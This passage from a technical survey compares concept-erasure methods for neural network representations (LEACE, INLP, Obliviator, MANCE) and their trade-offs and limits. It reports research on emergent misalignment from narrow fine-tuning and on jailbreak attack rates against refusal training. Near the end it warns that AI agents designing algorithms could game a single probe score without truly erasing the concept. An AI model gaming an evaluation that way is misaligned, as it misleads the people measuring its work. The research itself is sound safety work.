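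This mechanism favours men among nurses, the reverse of the usual bias. It may account for part of the rebound, but the reported gap is a root mean square over professions, which does not show which gender benefits.

Gender can also affect the prediction through the choice between 28 professions, because picking the profession with the highest score is a nonlinear operation. As in the earlier example with four clusters, every score can have the same average for women and men while the highest-scoring profession still depends on gender. Refitting moves the boundaries between professions to wherever they improve accuracy, including places that separate women from men.

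Whichever route dominated, a developer who erased gender for the sake of fairness would have done better to leave this classifier frozen.

### Retraining later layers

Linear erasure can leave traces of a concept that a nonlinear layer can make linearly readable again. In the earlier example, the two classes differ only in spread, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 along a coordinate x. Two ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The mean of |x| is 0.80 in the first class and 1.60 in the second, so a linear classifier can read the concept one layer later. A frozen layer computes such a function only if it already did so for another purpose, but training pushes the layer toward computing it whenever using the concept lowers the loss.

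Belrose and colleagues proposed applying concept scrubbing during pretraining or fine-tuning, but left open whether the model would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly instead. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* reports a severe test of what nonlinear networks can do with linearly erased data. The experiments used LEACE to remove linear information about the class from three image datasets, then trained networks from scratch to predict that same class.

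LEACE slowed learning and raised the final loss in every type of network tested, by similar amounts across widths and depths. The networks still learned, and the edited images remained easy for a person to recognise. In most applications, the erased concept is only one of many features useful for the task, so training should push a network less strongly to recover it.

Evaluators can miss the return of a concept if they stop training too early. Swin and ConvNeXt, two modern kinds of image network, at first learned more slowly with the label-dependent quadratic version of LEACE than with any other edit. An evaluator who stopped after ten epochs (passes through the training data) would have concluded that the erasure had worked. But after about 16 epochs, the networks' loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited images.

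Nonlinear erasure does not reliably prevent retrained layers from recovering a concept, because they can learn functions outside the family that the eraser was fitted against. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas et al., 2022) showed that preventing particular nonlinear classifiers from predicting a concept did not prevent other nonlinear classifiers from doing so.

Training can undo a projection multiplied into trainable weights, but a projection that runs as a separate, fixed operation stays in place. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines small networks that learn logical clauses. Fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could bring back an erased clause, and the weights moved almost directly back towards their values before the erasure. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that language models with steering edits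 built into their weights can recover the original behaviour without reversing the edit. Freezing the edited weights would prevent them from moving back, but would not prevent this second kind of recovery.

### Removing directions throughout fine-tuning

A developer can also keep the edit active while fine-tuning a model, so that the new weights do not rely on the removed directions. Casademunt and colleagues proposed this approach in 2025 and called it concept ablation fine-tuning.

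Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested a similar procedure on emergent misalignment, a side effect in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same responses twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Nadaf then used the differences between the hidden vectors to get four directions for each of four topics. The directions for different topics overlapped strongly.

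Nadaf then projected this subspace out of the hidden vectors on every forward pass during fine-tuning. Another language model rated the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3. Removing a random subspace of the same rank had no effect.

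But the projection also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. That did no harm here because the behaviour was bad, but a developer trying to teach a useful skill might lose it in the same way. The model may also have failed to generalise simply because it had not learned the narrow behaviour. The random control shows that the choice of directions matters, but not that the edit can prevent the side effects while preserving the narrow behaviour.

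The removed subspace also overlapped with one for writing style. The overlap was 0.18 on a scale where 1 means the subspaces coincide, compared with about 0.002 for random subspaces. The projection may therefore have removed some information about style.

The effect of erasure depended on when and where it was applied. Three attempts to edit the weights after fine-tuning left the tendency towards misalignment in place, and in one of them about 97% of the signal formed again inside the cleared subspace. Projecting the directions out of the weight gradients during training, instead of out of the hidden vectors, also made no difference (26.6% misaligned answers, against 26.7%). All of these results come from one model.

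### Retraining the layers that produce the vectors

Training the earlier layers can weaken a concept without removing a direction that other concepts need. Samanta and colleagues use small networks in which features A and B point in opposite directions. An encoder E maps the input x to a hidden vector h = Ex, and the outputs are x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b). Each feature enters h through its own column of E, so training can shrink B's column, e_B, while leaving A's intact.

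Samanta and colleagues started from the output suppression described earlier, which keeps the encoder fixed and minimises

E[(1/16)·Σᵢ(x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² + x̂_B²].

They then unfroze the encoder and trained three copies of each of 30 networks for 5,000 steps, each with a different objective:

- Other outputs, B present: minimise (1/16)·Σ(x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² over the 15 outputs other than B, with B appearing in the inputs as usual.
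- Other outputs, B absent: minimise the same loss, with B set to zero in every input.
- Output for B only: minimise (1/16)·(x̂_B − x_B)² + x̂_B².

The table shows how often a probe on the hidden vector ranked a random input with B above one without it, where 50% is chance. The tree probe is a nonlinear classifier built from decision trees. The noise column shows results with random noise added to the hidden vectors. The noise was a tenth of the vectors' typical size before suppression.

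| Training | Length of e_B | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise | Error on other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.200 | 87% | 93% | 92% | 0.0228 |
| Other outputs, B present | 0.0025 | 51% | 72% | 51% | 0.0152 |
| Other outputs, B absent | 0.200 | 70% | 93% | 92% | 0.0162 |
| Output for B only | 0.176 | 88% | 94% | 92% | 0.0270 |

Training only the other outputs almost eliminated e_B, although the loss contained no term for B's output. Training B's own output with a penalty barely weakened it. The cause is interference: B is independent of the other features, so its contribution to the hidden vector acts as noise in their outputs. If v is B's contribution direction and σ² is B's variance, the loss on the other outputs is

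L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/16)·vᵀHv,

where H measures how strongly those outputs respond to each direction. Gradient descent shrinks v along every direction to which they respond. When B is always zero, it causes no interference, and e_B keeps its length. The linear probe still falls to 70% in that case because the other columns of E change and alter the background against which the probe has to detect B.

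The formula assumes that B is independent of the other features and that the outputs' response to the hidden vector is fixed. If B helps to predict another feature, keeping part of B can lower the loss. Training only a profession output might therefore preserve gender information, so this mechanism is least reliable when concepts are correlated, which is also when erasure is difficult.

The other outputs improved, mostly because the encoder could now learn. When Samanta and colleagues unfroze it without suppressing B, the error fell from 0.0228 to 0.0165. Unfreezing it and training on the full suppression objective lowered the error to 0.0152, so weakening B accounts for only a small part of the gain. In another 30 networks, whose encoders had been trained from the start, this procedure lowered the error from 0.0150 to 0.0146. Weakening B therefore did not raise the other features' error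 on average, whereas LEACE did raise it in the networks with opposite features.

Less of B survived when the encoder trained faster. With the full objective and an encoder learning rate of 1% of the decoder's, e_B kept a length of 0.162 and the linear probe scored 81%. At equal rates, the length was 0.0023 and the linear probe scored 51%, but the tree probe still scored 72% on clean vectors. A new nonlinear layer could therefore still detect B, though a little noise would hide it.

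### Training a concept to be easier to separate

Training can also aim to rearrange the vectors so that a linear edit causes less collateral damage. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for harmful requests to language models. Its method, COCA (concept concentration), rewrites the training answers to these requests so that the model first names the unsafe concepts in a request and then refuses.

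They motivate it with a theorem that removing all information about a concept always changes the vectors more than replacing them with a constant, but this cannot hold in general. In the earlier example with X₂ = X₁ + Z, mapping the vectors to (X₁, X₁) removes all information about Z with a mean squared change of 1, compared with 3 for replacing them with a constant.

A second result is that, in a simplified model with one classifier for harmfulness and another for the reply, the covariance between the vectors and harmfulness lies along the harmfulness classifier's weights after training. For a concept with two classes, this covariance lies along a single direction anyway, so the result does not show that the concept has become linear.

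The experiments used 10,000 harmful and 60,000 helpful requests. Yang and colleagues trained LoFiT and ReFT, two methods that learn small changes to a model's internal vectors, on either the ordinary answers or the rewritten ones. They also tested circuit breakers, which redirect harmful vectors during training, and ACE, an affine edit that needs no training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table shows the average share of harmful prompts that got past the model's refusals across six kinds of attack, and the average accuracy on five mathematics and coding tests.

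| Method | Training data | Successful attacks | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoFiT | Ordinary | 44.9% | 43.6% |
| LoFiT | COCA | 10.4% | 44.3% |
| ReFT | Ordinary | 44.3% | 43.3% |
| ReFT | COCA | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Circuit breakers | Without COCA | 7.8% | 44.1% |
| Circuit breakers | COCA | 7.0% | 45.0% |
| ACE | None | 9.3% | 7.3% |

COCA made LoFiT and ReFT much safer without lowering task accuracy. It also reduced over-refusal, a common side effect of safety training. Qwen2.5 7B refused 21.2% of 250 safe prompts after training on COCA data, compared with 32.8% after training on ordinary data.

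The rewritten answers also teach the model to reason about harm before it replies, which could explain the improvement without any change in how linear the concept is. When the researchers replaced the specific concepts with one fixed phrase, more attacks succeeded, so the content of the reasoning matters. Harmful and helpful prompts were further apart after COCA in two-dimensional plots of the hidden vectors, but such plots do not measure what a linear edit would damage.

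ACE, the method closest to linear erasure, reduced task accuracy to 7.3%, but the main comparison applies it only to models without COCA training. To test directly whether COCA training makes erasure less harmful, one could apply ACE to models with and without it and compare how much task accuracy they lose at the same attack rate.

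## Comparing methods by erasure strength and preserved function

A fair comparison of erasure methods has to measure both how much of the target concept survives and how much else changes. Otherwise, a method can seem harmless because it removes little of the concept, or thorough because it damages everything. If the two measurements are plotted against each other, each edit is a point, and the points a method can reach form its trade-off curve.

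### Reading a trade-off curve

In the *LEACE* paper, Belrose and colleagues plotted the results of their experiment on erasing gender from BERT's vectors. The vertical axis shows how accurately a logistic regression predicts gender after the edit, and the horizontal axis shows the mean squared distance between the edited and original vectors. The ideal edit lies at the lower left, where the regression predicts gender no better than chance and the vectors have barely moved. LEACE came closest to that corner, followed by RLACE.

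INLP produces a curve because the user can stop it after any round. Each round removes another direction, which increases the distance. LEACE produces a single point because its formula has no adjustable parameter. Applying the LEACE edit at partial strength would give intermediate points, but these matter only for frozen classifiers.

Later studies measure damage by the drop in control-concept accuracy instead of by distance. A method whose curve lies below another's everywhere leaks less at every level of damage. When the curves cross, the ranking depends on where the methods are compared. One solution is to set a maximum level of damage and compare the leakage that remains within that limit. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* instead matches methods on linear leakage and compares how much task accuracy each one keeps. Matching on leakage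 suits a user who must reach a given level of erasure, while a damage limit suits one who must not lose more than a given amount of accuracy.

### Obliviator

Obliviator, a method by Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aims to stop nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones, and to trace what this costs along the way. It relies on a generalisation of the cross-covariance matrix. A concept is linearly guarded when the squared singular values of that matrix add up to zero. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) computes the same sum after passing the vectors and the labels through a large family of smooth nonlinear functions. If the family is rich enough, HSIC is zero only when the vectors and the concept are statistically independent, and then no classifier of any kind can predict the concept. From n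 examples, one can estimate it as

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²,

where K holds the similarity of every pair of vectors, L the similarity of every pair of labels, and H centres the matrices.

Let X be the original vector, Y the control concept, X′ the input to the current round and R its output. Each round has two steps:

1. Train a neural network to minimise HSIC(R, Z) − τ₁·HSIC(R, Y) − τ₂·HSIC(R, X) − τ₃·HSIC(R, X′), where the weights τ set the importance of what should survive.
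2. Find functions of R that covary as strongly as possible with Y, X and X′ but not at all with Z, and pass their values to the next round.

HSIC combines all forms of dependence into one number, so the first step tends to lose weak signals about the control concept. The second step makes those signals more prominent before the next round. Without labels for Y, the method drops the Y term and relies on X and X′.

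Each round adds a point to the curve. Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator kept higher task accuracy than earlier methods at every level of erasure, and that erasure reduced accuracy less on vectors from more capable language models, which separate concepts better. But Avitan and colleagues point out that R can have a different number of dimensions from X. In that case, R can serve as input to a new classifier but cannot go back into the frozen model that produced X.

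### How MANCE restricts its edits

MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure) keeps the original dimensions. Avitan and colleagues, who developed it, observe that vectors from real inputs occupy only a thin, curved region of the space, called a manifold. In their data on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates but vary locally in only about 34 to 53 dimensions. Avitan and colleagues hypothesise that an edit that stays inside this region does less damage than an equally effective edit that leaves it.

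In each of 60 rounds, MANCE edits every vector x as follows:

1. Find the nearest neighbours of x among the unedited vectors, and compute the perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_r in which these neighbours vary most. The singular values σ₁, …, σ_r measure how much they vary along each one.
2. Take a neural network trained to predict the target concept, and compute the direction u in which its prediction changes fastest at x. MANCE retrains this network every eight rounds.
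3. Keep only the part of u that lies along the neighbours' directions, and give more weight to directions with more variation: d = Σ σ_l(v_lᵀu)v_l.
4. Scale d to length 1, call the result û, and replace x with x − λ(xᵀû)û. The factor λ is as large as possible without moving x further than a tenth of its average distance to its neighbours.

MANCE makes little use of the direction the network selects if natural vectors hardly vary along it. The last step limits the movement in each round, so the total movement can exceed that limit.

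A variant called MANCE+ applies LEACE first. MANCE++ applies LEACE and then CovMatch, the rank-2 covariance edit described earlier. The improvement takes more computing time. For one concept in Qwen2.5 1.5B, MANCE took about eight minutes on a GPU, compared with under half a minute for Obliviator and four seconds for LEACE. MANCE also has to search for neighbours again for each new input it edits.

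### Results on 13 language models

Avitan and colleagues compared these methods on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, using vectors from the middle layer. They erased sycophancy, gender, and the safety of a response, and checked one control for each, which were the preferred answer, profession, and helpfulness, respectively. This gives 39 combinations of model and concept, which they call settings. Each setting has 7,200 examples for training, 2,400 for deciding when to stop training the probes, and 2,400 for testing.

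To measure leakage, they trained a new two-layer neural network on the edited vectors. For iterative methods, they reported the round with the least leakage among those within the damage budget. The table shows mean leakage in percentage points at four budgets, from loosest to strictest. The first number in brackets is the number of settings in which leakage was within half a point of zero, and the second is the number in which the method met the budget. IGBP is the gradient-based method from *Shielded Representations*, and AmbCE++ is MANCE++ without the restriction to neighbours' directions.

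| Method | 10 points | 5 points | 3 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 (5/39) | 18.6 (5/39) | 18.6 (5/39) | 18.3 (5/38) |
| LEACE + CovMatch | 8.9 (16/39) | 8.9 (16/38) | 8.9 (16/38) | 9.6 (12/30) |
| INLP | 13.6 (8/39) | 13.7 (8/39) | 13.8 (7/39) | 14.1 (7/38) |
| IGBP | 9.4 (4/38) | 9.4 (4/38) | 9.4 (4/38) | 9.5 (4/37) |
| Obliviator | 2.7 (17/39) | 4.0 (13/39) | 4.0 (13/39) | 4.3 (13/39) |
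| AmbCE++ | 9.8 (12/33) | 10.0 (11/32) | 9.8 (11/30) | 5.7 (7/20) |
| MANCE | 1.6 (28/39) | 1.8 (24/39) | 2.0 (20/39) | 5.3 (13/35) |
| MANCE+ | 0.6 (30/39) | 0.7 (29/39) | 1.0 (25/39) | 1.4 (23/38) |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 (35/39) | 0.0 (34/38) | 0.0 (32/37) | 1.6 (19/33) |

At budgets of three points or more, MANCE++ leaks least. At a one-point budget, MANCE+ leaks slightly less and reaches chance in more settings, probably because CovMatch uses up the budget in MANCE++. LEACE alone meets the one-point budget in 38 settings, and adding CovMatch reduces that to 30. CovMatch can be expected to damage controls that correlate with the erased concept. In Gemma 3 12B, for example, erasing gender with LEACE and CovMatch lowered profession accuracy by 8.7 points.

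LEACE left 13.3 points of leakage for sycophancy, 20.4 for gender and 22.2 for safety. Adding CovMatch lowered the leakage to 0.3, 14.8 and 11.5 points, so the probe's signal for sycophancy lay almost entirely in the classes' means and covariances. Only gender and safety needed the iterative part of MANCE++. Gender was the hardest to erase without harming the control. MANCE++ reached chance on gender in 3 of the 13 models with a one-point budget and in 12 with a five-point budget. Obliviator did not reach it in any model with either budget.

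### Coverage

A method covers a setting if at least one of its edits stays within the damage budget. The averages above include only covered settings, so the set of settings differs between rows and between columns in the same row. For example, mean leakage for AmbCE++ rises from 5.7 to 9.8 points when the budget loosens from one point to three, because the average then includes ten more settings, mostly harder ones. A looser budget can never make the best available edit for a setting worse.

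The distortion is larger in the image experiments. Avitan and colleagues encoded CelebA photographs with the image network CLIP and erased each of 40 attributes in turn. The table shows the results when the controls were the five attributes most correlated with the target. The numbers have the same meaning as before, but are now out of 40.

| Method | 10 points | 5 points | 3 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
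| LEACE | 6.4 (16/40) | 6.4 (16/40) | 6.2 (16/37) | 3.9 (11/20) |
| INLP | 5.5 (26/40) | 5.5 (26/40) | 5.6 (26/40) | 5.8 (26/40) |
| Obliviator | 0.0 (34/34) | 0.0 (30/30) | 0.0 (15/15) | 0.0 (2/2) |
| AmbCE++ | 4.7 (23/40) | 5.8 (17/33) | 7.4 (10/20) | 2.2 (1/3) |
| MANCE | 1.0 (31/40) | 2.1 (31/40) | 2.9 (30/40) | 4.3 (23/40) |
| MANCE+ | 1.1 (34/40) | 2.9 (31/40) | 3.1 (27/36) | 2.2 (17/22) |
| MANCE++ | 1.7 (36/40) | 2.5 (33/38) | 2.6 (28/34) | 0.5 (15/19) |

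LEACE makes the same edit at every budget, but its mean leakage rises from 3.9 points at the strictest budget, one point, to 6.4 at the loosest because the averages cover different attributes. The one-point average leaves out 20 attributes, which leak about 8.9 points on average. Obliviator's perfect score at one point covers only two of the 40 attributes.

Counting how many of the 40 attributes a method brings to chance within the budget avoids this problem and changes the ranking. At a one-point budget, INLP succeeds on 26 attributes, MANCE on 23 and MANCE++ on 15. MANCE leads at three points, and MANCE++ leads at five points or more. When the controls are the five least correlated attributes, MANCE++ leads even at one point, with 35 attributes against 26 for INLP. MANCE++ therefore loses its advantage on images when the controls are closely related to the target and the budget is tight.

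Coverage also favours methods that work in small steps. The first rounds of MANCE hardly change the vectors, so at least one round usually meets the budget, while MANCE++ makes two complete edits before its first round. A fairer average would include the unedited vectors as an option for every method, and would count the full original leakage wherever no edit meets the budget.

The MANCE paper is inconsistent about Obliviator's coverage on text. One comparison gives coverage as 13 to 19 of the 39 settings and attributes Obliviator's low leakage there to easy cases, but the main results and the setting-by-setting figures show an edit within budget in all 39. The lower numbers may be counts of settings at chance. Obliviator's coverage problem is therefore well supported for images but not for text.

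### The test without the restriction

AmbCE++ uses the same preliminary edits and the same kind of probe as MANCE++, but follows the probe's full gradient. It leaks 6 to 10 points on text and often fails to meet the budget. Avitan and colleagues conclude that MANCE++'s advantage comes from the restriction to natural directions.

However, AmbCE++ also lacks MANCE++'s limit on how far a vector may move, so the comparison does not isolate that one feature. To match the size of the steps, Avitan and colleagues set λ to 29.31, its average value in MANCE++. But λ multiplies a vector's component along the chosen direction, so the distance moved depends on that component as well as on λ. For example, if the average distance to the neighbours is 10, MANCE++ moves the vector by at most 1. It then uses λ = 10 for a component of 0.1 and λ = 50 for a component of 0.02, and moves the vector by 1 in both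 cases. If AmbCE++ applies the same update formula with λ fixed at 29.31, it moves a vector with a component of 0.1 by 2.9, and one with a component of 1 by 29.

The results therefore support the combination of taking small steps and moving along natural directions. One could test the effect of the directions alone by following the full gradient but moving each vector exactly as far as MANCE++ does.

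### What the leakage figures can miss

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors, so its 18 points of leakage are consistent with it. In Llama 3.2 3B, the neural probe still detected sycophancy with 89.6% accuracy after LEACE, compared with 55.1% for guessing the majority class. After CovMatch, the probe's accuracy fell to that 55.1% baseline. The class means were already equal after LEACE, so the probe must have relied on differences in spread. He et al. test LEACE with nonlinear classifiers too, for the same reason.

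The probes can also understate leakage, because Avitan and colleagues trained them on the same 7,200 examples they used to fit the erasers. LEACE makes the class means exactly equal on those examples, but some of the difference returns in new data. In the earlier model, coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the class means are two standard deviations apart. Under those assumptions, with the 5,376 dimensions of Gemma 3 27B, an edit fitted on 7,200 examples leaves about 43% of the squared difference. A linear classifier trained on plenty of new examples would then be right about 74% of the time. Real vectors vary in fewer directions, so the true remainder is probably smaller, but a probe trained on the fitting data can't detect it.

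Leakage also depends on the type of probe. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests the same edited vectors with a neural network, a support vector machine, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples. On Bias in Bios, they predict gender 1.9, 0.6 and 3.1 points better than the majority guess, respectively. On a set of tweets where the control is whether the tweet mentions another user, the margins are 2.8, 5.9 and 7.2 points. On a separate set of tweets, where sentiment is the control, the neural network detects the most leakage. No probe was strongest on all three datasets, so zero leakage against one small network is weak evidence that the concept is gone. The probe that evaluates MANCE also has only 128 hidden units, while the network MANCE trains against has 512.

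Avitan and colleagues select the best round by its score on the test examples, which biases the comparison in favour of iterative methods. MANCE has up to 60 chances to score near zero, while LEACE has one. With 2,400 test examples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about one point. Noise of that size is far too small to explain the gap between MANCE++ and LEACE, but it matters for differences of a point or less.

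Control accuracy is also noisy. After LEACE erased gender from Gemma 3 12B, measured profession accuracy rose by 3.5 points, even though applying a fixed function to a vector cannot add information. If retraining a probe can shift the score that much, some edits will pass or fail a one-point limit on lost control accuracy by chance. The image tests use 300 photographs per attribute, so a one-point drop averaged over five controls is a net loss of 15 correct answers out of 1,500.

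### What control accuracy can miss

The control probes in these comparisons are newly trained, so they measure what information remains in the vectors, not what a frozen model can still use. Newly trained linear classifiers without a weight penalty would give LEACE and full-rank SAL the same scores for both erasure and preserved function, yet scrubbing LLaMA 7B with SAL raised its loss far more than scrubbing it with LEACE. MANCE's edited vectors could be inserted back into a language model, but the evidence for MANCE comes only from probes.

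The budget includes only the listed controls, so an edit that preserves profession but destroys information about a biography's topic, tone or language would still pass the gender test. A one-point budget for the average of five image attributes also allows one attribute to fall by five points if the others stay the same.

The results reported for different methods therefore rest on quite different tests:

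| Result | Probe for the target | Measure of preserved function | Model state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LEACE*: gender at chance after a small edit to BERT's vectors | New logistic regression | Mean squared distance | No later model involved |
| *LEACE*: 79.3% to 77.3% after the same edit | New logistic regression | Profession accuracy | Frozen classifier |
| *LEACE*: 78.1% after refitting | New logistic regression | Profession accuracy | Refitted classifier |
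| *LEACE*: 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte in LLaMA 7B | None | Next-token loss | Frozen language model, all layers edited |
| Avitan and colleagues: MANCE++ leaks 1.6 points on text at a one-point budget | New two-layer neural network | Accuracy on one control concept | New classifier |
| Avitan and colleagues: MANCE++ leaks 0.5 points on 19 of 40 image attributes | New two-layer neural network | Mean accuracy on five related attributes | New classifiers |
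| *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*: 0.6 to 3.1 points on Bias in Bios | Three new nonlinear classifiers | Profession accuracy of 73.3% to 75.4% | New classifiers |

### Limits that apply to every method

Some loss is unavoidable with any method. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) calculates how much information an edited vector R can keep about the original X if no classifier can recover any information about Z from R. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and the mutual information I(R; X) is the amount by which knowing R reduces it. Perfect erasure means I(R; Z) = 0.

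The edit uses only X, so once X is known, Z adds nothing to what can be said about R. This gives

I(R; X) = I(R; X, Z) = I(R; Z) + I(R; X | Z) = I(R; X | Z) ≤ H(X | Z).

The edit therefore loses at least H(X) − H(X | Z) = I(X; Z), which is all the information the vector held about the concept. For two equally common classes that the vector identifies perfectly, the minimum loss is one bit. An edit that keeps u bits must leave at least u − H(X | Z) bits about the concept.

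The derivation assumes a finite set of possible vectors, each occurring in only one class. An edit can reach the limit when every class has the same list of probabilities, even though the vectors differ. It does so by mapping each class's vectors one-to-one onto the same set of outputs.

Suppose four equally common vectors represent a female nurse, a female surgeon, a male nurse and a male surgeon. Mapping both nurses to one output and both surgeons to another erases gender, keeps profession, and loses one of the two bits. Mapping the female nurse and the male surgeon to one output, and the other two to another, also erases gender and keeps one bit, but that bit contains no information about profession. An edit can therefore reach the limit and still destroy the control concept.

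The same argument gives a limit for a control concept Y:

I(R; Y) ≤ H(Y | Z).

In the chest radiograph example, where collapsed lungs are much more common in patients with a tube, the collapsed-lung labels carry about 0.65 bits of information. Perfectly erasing the tube concept leaves at most 0.50 bits.

The unavoidable damage can also fall on a small group. Suppose a classifier recognises every collapsed lung before the edit. Perfectly erasing the tube forces it to flag the same share of patients with and without one. Its overall accuracy is highest, at up to 94%, when that share is 11%. But 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, so flagging only 11% of them limits accuracy in this group to at most 23%. The classifier would still meet a damage budget that allows average accuracy to fall by six points.

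Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also built perfect erasure functions, which are edits designed to reach the limit. When the distributions don't match, the edit maps each class onto a shared distribution partly at random, and the method is designed to minimize that randomness. On artificial three-dimensional data with matching distributions, these functions reached the limit. INLP and LEACE kept much of the information but leaked the concept, while two nonlinear methods erased the concept but lost most of the other information.

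In high-dimensional data, the distributions must be estimated from samples, so the guarantee depends on the quality of the estimate. On GloVe and OpenAI text embeddings, the functions leaked less information about the concept than the other methods did, but preserved only about as much other information as the nonlinear ones. Preservation was measured by how well a neural network could reconstruct the original vectors, which does not show whether a frozen model could use the edited ones.

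Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the vectors could hold the concept in encrypted form, where no feasible probe would find it. A measured leakage of zero therefore means only that the probes tried so far did not detect the concept.

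### Algorithms found by AI agents

d_model, a group that works on interpretability and on training environments for AI agents, announced in 2026 that it had asked language-model agents to invent erasure algorithms. It reported that the agents' algorithms outperform LEACE against nonlinear probes while keeping the edits equally surgical. The announcement gives no leakage or control scores, so the algorithms have no place yet on the curves above.

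LEACE is a weak baseline for testing that claim. In the comparison on text, every other method left less nonlinear leakage than LEACE, and adding CovMatch roughly halved the leakage while taking only a few more seconds. MANCE++ and Obliviator would be stronger baselines.

d_model attributes the agents' success to having a good quantitative target. This also creates a risk, because agents that try many algorithms against one score may find edits that defeat a particular probe without removing the concept. Scoring the final algorithms with probe types, models and control concepts that the agents never had access to would test for that.
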